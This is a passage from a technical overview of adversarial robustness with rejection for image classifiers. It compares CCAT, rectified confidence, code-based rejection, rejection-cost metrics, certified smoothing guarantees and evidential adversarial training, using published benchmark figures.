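The fading target also reduces the conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Suppose 70% of inputs sit at one point with one label, and 30% sit exactly ε away with another. Ordinary adversarial training trains the classifier towards both labels at both points, so the best classifier it can produce gives the more common label everywhere and is wrong 30% of the time. CCAT trains only for low confidence at a distance of ε, and the best classifier under its loss labels both points correctly.

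### CCAT under other norms

The table gives robust error on CIFAR-10 with the 1% limit. The comparison network used ordinary adversarial training, also with half of each batch attacked, and could reject images under the same rule. Both networks were trained only on L∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03.

| Attack | Budget | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, as in training | 0.03 | 62.7% | 68.4% |
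| L∞, doubled | 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 | 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1 | 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0 | 10 pixels | 74.4% | 23.0% |

CCAT did slightly worse against the attack used in training but much better under every other norm. The L2 budget was four times the usual 0.5 and the L1 budget was twice the usual 12, so these were severe tests. CCAT also beat a network trained on L2 and L1 attacks by multi steepest descent, although that network had trained with smaller budgets. Its robust error was 88.5% under L2 and 68.6% under L1. CCAT's error on accepted clean images was 6.7%, compared with 15.5% after ordinary adversarial training.

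Even so, an attacker using L2 or L1 perturbations could get a wrong label past the threshold for more than half of the images. CCAT also failed almost completely on CIFAR-10 when the L∞ budget doubled. On MNIST, by contrast, its robust error rose only from 7.4% to 11.9% when the L∞ budget increased from 0.3 to 0.4, whereas the adversarially trained network failed completely at 0.4.

Another strength of CCAT is its low confidence on inputs far from the data. Stutz and colleagues started some attacks from random noise instead of a photograph and looked for nearby inputs that the network would accept. These attacks succeeded 75% of the time on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and never on the one trained with CCAT.

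CCAT is also unusually hard to test. It makes the network's output almost flat near the edge of the budget, so gradients give an attacker little guidance. Stutz and colleagues adapted their attack by undoing any step that did not help and shortening the next one. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, CCAT's robust error was 23.6% in the best single run and 39.1% when they took the worst result for each image across 84 runs. The figures for the adversarially trained network were much closer, at 52.1% and 56.0%. A more thorough search may find more failures in CCAT.

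Such tests take a lot of computation. The two main gradient attacks used 11 runs of 1,000 steps and 50 runs of 200 steps, for a total of 21,000 passes per image. For 1,000 images and one norm, that is 21 million passes, about a quarter of Jung and Szyller's training run.

### Later attacks on CCAT

In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) retested CCAT on CIFAR-10 and compared it with TRADES, which trains a network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images. They also added their own score, rectified confidence, to both methods.

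The idea starts from true confidence, the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose the network gives its chosen class a probability of 0.7. If the choice is right, true confidence is 0.7, and if it is wrong, true confidence is at most 0.3. Among images with confidence above 0.5, true confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Nobody can compute true confidence without knowing the label, so Pang and colleagues train a small extra network to estimate it. This network outputs a number A between 0 and 1, and rectified confidence is:

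rectified confidence = confidence × A

If A is accurate enough, combining a confidence threshold with a rectified-confidence threshold of 0.5 still separates right answers from wrong ones. The proof doesn't show that training will make A accurate on attacked images.

The table gives accuracy on accepted images when the system may reject at most 5% of the images it classifies correctly. The multi-target attack aims for the wrong classes in turn. The other columns that report accuracy under attack use 100-step PGD.

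| Training and score | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L∞, 16/255 | L2, 0.5 | Multi-target L∞, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT, confidence | 92.4% | 51.7% | 45.1% | 67.1% | 34.2% |
| CCAT, rectified confidence | 94.1% | 53.9% | 48.0% | 68.0% | 36.5% |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.1% | 57.6% | 37.6% | 67.9% | 53.7% |
| TRADES, rectified confidence | 86.5% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 69.0% | 54.8% |

With the same norm and budget, CCAT did 17.5 points worse under the multi-target attack than under PGD, while TRADES did only 3.9 points worse. CCAT was therefore much less robust than its PGD results suggested. CCAT kept its advantage at the doubled L∞ budget under PGD, but it had no advantage under L2 at the usual budget of 0.5. Stutz and colleagues found a large L2 advantage for CCAT at a budget of 2.

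These figures may be unfair to CCAT, which is designed to reject attacked images, even those it would label correctly. If the 5% limit applies to attacked images, the threshold has to be low enough to accept nearly all the ones CCAT labels correctly, which is the opposite of what the method is meant to do. With a threshold set from clean images, CCAT would reject more attacked images. The sharp fall under the multi-target attack is still a reason not to rely on PGD to test it.

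Rectified confidence improved every result, but only by about 0.4 to 3 points. A better score could in principle help much more. In another test, an adversarially trained network had 53.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD without rejection and 57.2% with rejection by confidence. Rejection by true confidence would have given 88.8%.

Pang and colleagues also attacked the classifier and the new score together. The smallest L2 perturbation that fooled the classifier alone averaged 0.87, and the smallest that also passed the rejection test averaged 3.28. But to pass, an image had to score above the median training image, so a system with this threshold would reject about half of all clean images. The gap would probably be much smaller at a threshold that rejected few clean images.

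### Rejecting images the classifier would get right

CCAT can reject attacked images even when the attack has failed. Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023) measured this on MNIST in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*. They generated L∞ attacks against a separate network and tested them on CCAT, first without rejection and then with several thresholds.

They compared it with their own system, which uses 16 networks. Each network decides whether an image belongs to a particular group of digits, and the 16 yes-or-no answers form a code. The codes for any two digits differ in at least eight places, so the system can correct up to three wrong answers. It rejects an image if the image's code differs from every digit's code in more than three places.

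| L∞ budget | CCAT, correct without rejection | CCAT, rejected at a threshold of 0.3 | Code system, correct | Code system, rejected | Code system, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.2% | 100% | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.10 | 73.6% | 100% | 93.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 0.30 | 10.4% | 100% | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.1% |

At a budget of 0.05, CCAT rejected every image, although it would have classified 91.2% of them correctly. At 0.30, rejecting everything was clearly better, since the code system mislabeled 87.1% of the images.

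A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. In Fentham and colleagues' tests, it rejected only 0.1% of clean images. Stutz and colleagues' 1% rule would put the threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, so it would also have rejected every image that a threshold of 0.3 rejected.

The training target explains the result. On MNIST, the training budget in Stutz and colleagues' recipe is 0.3, so a perturbation of 0.05 is a sixth of the budget. At that size, the network is trained to give the correct class a probability of 0.25, which is already below the threshold.

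The finding that CCAT gave no wrong answers is less reliable. Fentham and colleagues again found none when they attacked it directly, but Stutz and colleagues had measured a robust error of 7.4% at 0.3 with attacks that maximise confidence.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found the same problem with even smaller perturbations. They tested CCAT on MNIST with an L∞ budget of 0.4. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.5% robust accuracy by the usual measure, which counts rejecting an attacked image as a success. But for 99.3% of test images, it rejected at least one version perturbed by no more than 0.02.

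Whether this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. If a self-driving car's system rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to take over, so an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service doesn't need to produce a wrong label. The 1% limit doesn't protect against this because it applies only to clean images.

### Putting a price on rejection

Chen and colleagues propose a measure that penalises a system for rejecting small perturbations but not large ones. For perturbations up to αε, where α is a chosen share of the budget ε, the system must give the correct label, and a rejection counts as an error. For perturbations between αε and ε, it may give the correct label or reject.

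Rejecting a perturbed image never counts as an error at α = 0 and always does at α = 1, as in ordinary robust accuracy. Plotting accuracy for every α shows how much of a system's apparent robustness depends on rejecting small changes. At α = 0.05, rejecting a perturbation of up to 0.02 on MNIST, which is 5% of the budget of 0.4, counts as an error, and CCAT's accuracy falls from 75.5% at α = 0 to at most 0.7%.

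The curve can also give a single figure. Suppose the cost of a rejection falls steadily from 1 for a clean image to 0 at the full budget, and a wrong label always costs 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the total loss is then the average error over all values of α. For CCAT it is at least:

0.05 × 24.5% + 0.95 × 99.3% ≈ 95.6%

The usual measure gives the same system a robust error of 24.5%. The difference comes entirely from deciding that rejections have a cost.

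Avoiding these rejections takes a more robust classifier. For tasks with two classes, Chen and colleagues construct a system that rejects every input within δε of the classifier's decision boundary, where δ is a number between 0 and 1. Its error at α is no higher than the ordinary robust error of the original classifier at a budget of:

ε′ = max((α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε)

The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejections of perturbed inputs are not penalized (α = 0), the classifier only has to be robust at half the budget, as in Tramèr's theorem. If the system must correctly label every perturbation up to half the budget (α = 1/2), the classifier has to be robust at three quarters of it. The benefit of rejection shrinks as the defender rules out more unnecessary rejections, and it disappears at α = 1.

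Chen and colleagues used this idea to combine adversarial training with rejecting inputs near which the model's predictions are inconsistent. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods, under both familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The exact construction would require checking every input for a nearby boundary, so a practical version has to approximate that search.

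A simpler option is to penalize every rejection equally. *ATRO* (Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, 2020) trains a classifier and a separate rejection function with a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and a fixed penalty below 0.5 for a rejection. The training attack tries to maximize the penalty. The fixed penalty discourages needless rejections, but it is the same for a heavily altered image as for a clean one. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the method reached only 36.0% accuracy on accepted images under PGD at 8/255, well below CCAT and TRADES.

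### Guarantees and recent training methods

Tests can only show that particular attacks failed. Däubener, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees*, prove how large a perturbation must be to cause a confident error. They build on randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common class gets a share p_A of the answers and the next gets p_B, then no L2 perturbation smaller than this can change the result:

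R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the point on the standard normal distribution below which that share lies. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, R is 0.64. The defender estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Däubener and colleagues add rejection and calculate two distances. If an attacker changes an input by less than the first distance, the system keeps its label and stays confident, so the attacker can't force a rejection. Within the second distance, the system either keeps its label or becomes uncertain, so the attacker can't cause a confident error. On CIFAR-10, the second distance was up to 20.93% larger than the distance guaranteed without rejection.

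The proof ensures that a stronger attack can't break the guarantee, but the guarantee still depends on the norm. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 guarantee of 0.64 covers all L∞ perturbations only up to about 3/255, and all L1 perturbations only up to 0.64, far below the usual budget of 12.

More robust classifiers don't necessarily benefit more from rejection. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared many adversarial training methods using the same networks, data augmentation and attacks. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made the classifiers worse at assigning higher uncertainty to errors than to correct answers. A threshold then has to reject more correct answers to remove the same number of errors.

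Their own method, evidential adversarial training, aims to keep the network confident when a perturbation leaves its label correct. The network gives each class an amount of evidence eⱼ, which is zero or more, and the class probabilities are:

pⱼ = (eⱼ + 1) / Σₖ(eₖ + 1)

For three classes with evidence of 8, 0 and 1, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.08 and 0.17. With no evidence for any class, each probability is one third. The system rejects an image if the entropy of these probabilities, −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ, is too high. Entropy is 0.72 in the first case and 1.10 in the second.

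During training, PGD searches for the perturbation that most changes the logarithms of the values eⱼ + 1, and the loss penalises that change. If no logarithm changes by more than 0.1, no probability can change by more than a factor of 1.22, so a probability of 0.75 stays above 0.61. CCAT does the opposite and trains the model to lower its confidence as soon as the attack perturbs the image.

In Sournac and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with a wide residual network, evidential training gave a better combination of accuracy and uncertainty ranking than earlier adversarial training methods, averaged over clean and AutoAttack-perturbed images. But AutoAttack searches for wrong labels regardless of the model's confidence in them, so an attack that also lowers the entropy could cause more errors that the threshold fails to reject.
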